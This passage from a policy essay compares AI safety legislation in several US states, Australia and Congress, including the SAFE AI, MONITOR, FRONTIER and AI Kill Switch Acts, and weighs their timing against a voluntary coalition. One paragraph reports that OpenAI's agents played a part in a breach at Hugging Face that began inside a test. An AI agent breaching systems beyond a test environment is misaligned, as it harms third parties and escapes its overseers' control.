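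Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in the overview *United States* that the Illinois audits go further. Connecticut has passed narrower rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers.

In Australia, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that developers of the most capable models would have to accept independent evaluation, report serious incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks, among other duties. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that legislation should follow in early 2027. The duties are not yet mandatory, despite the article's title, and the government has not settled the penalties.

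The American bills would give the federal government much more power than it has now. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 4 December, compared three of them. The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws.

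The bills differ over who does the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models against government standards, which the models would have to meet before a company could use them, even internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. These are closer to the private overseers Ball has in mind, except that developers could not opt out. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its verification organisations would need a standard from elsewhere, which a coalition could supply.

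The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models may improve, which a voluntary coalition could hardly attempt without antitrust trouble. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, said in the announcement, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

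A legally enforceable standard can still fail if its terms are badly defined. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, and its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach at Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

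None of these federal bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Republican Jay Obernolte, an original sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a December vote on a combined package. He has not formally backed the revised version. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and seem eager to act, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

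Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, the government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. A coalition with a two-year term could cover much of that delay, and the regulator could then start with a test that developers had already used and whose faults were known.
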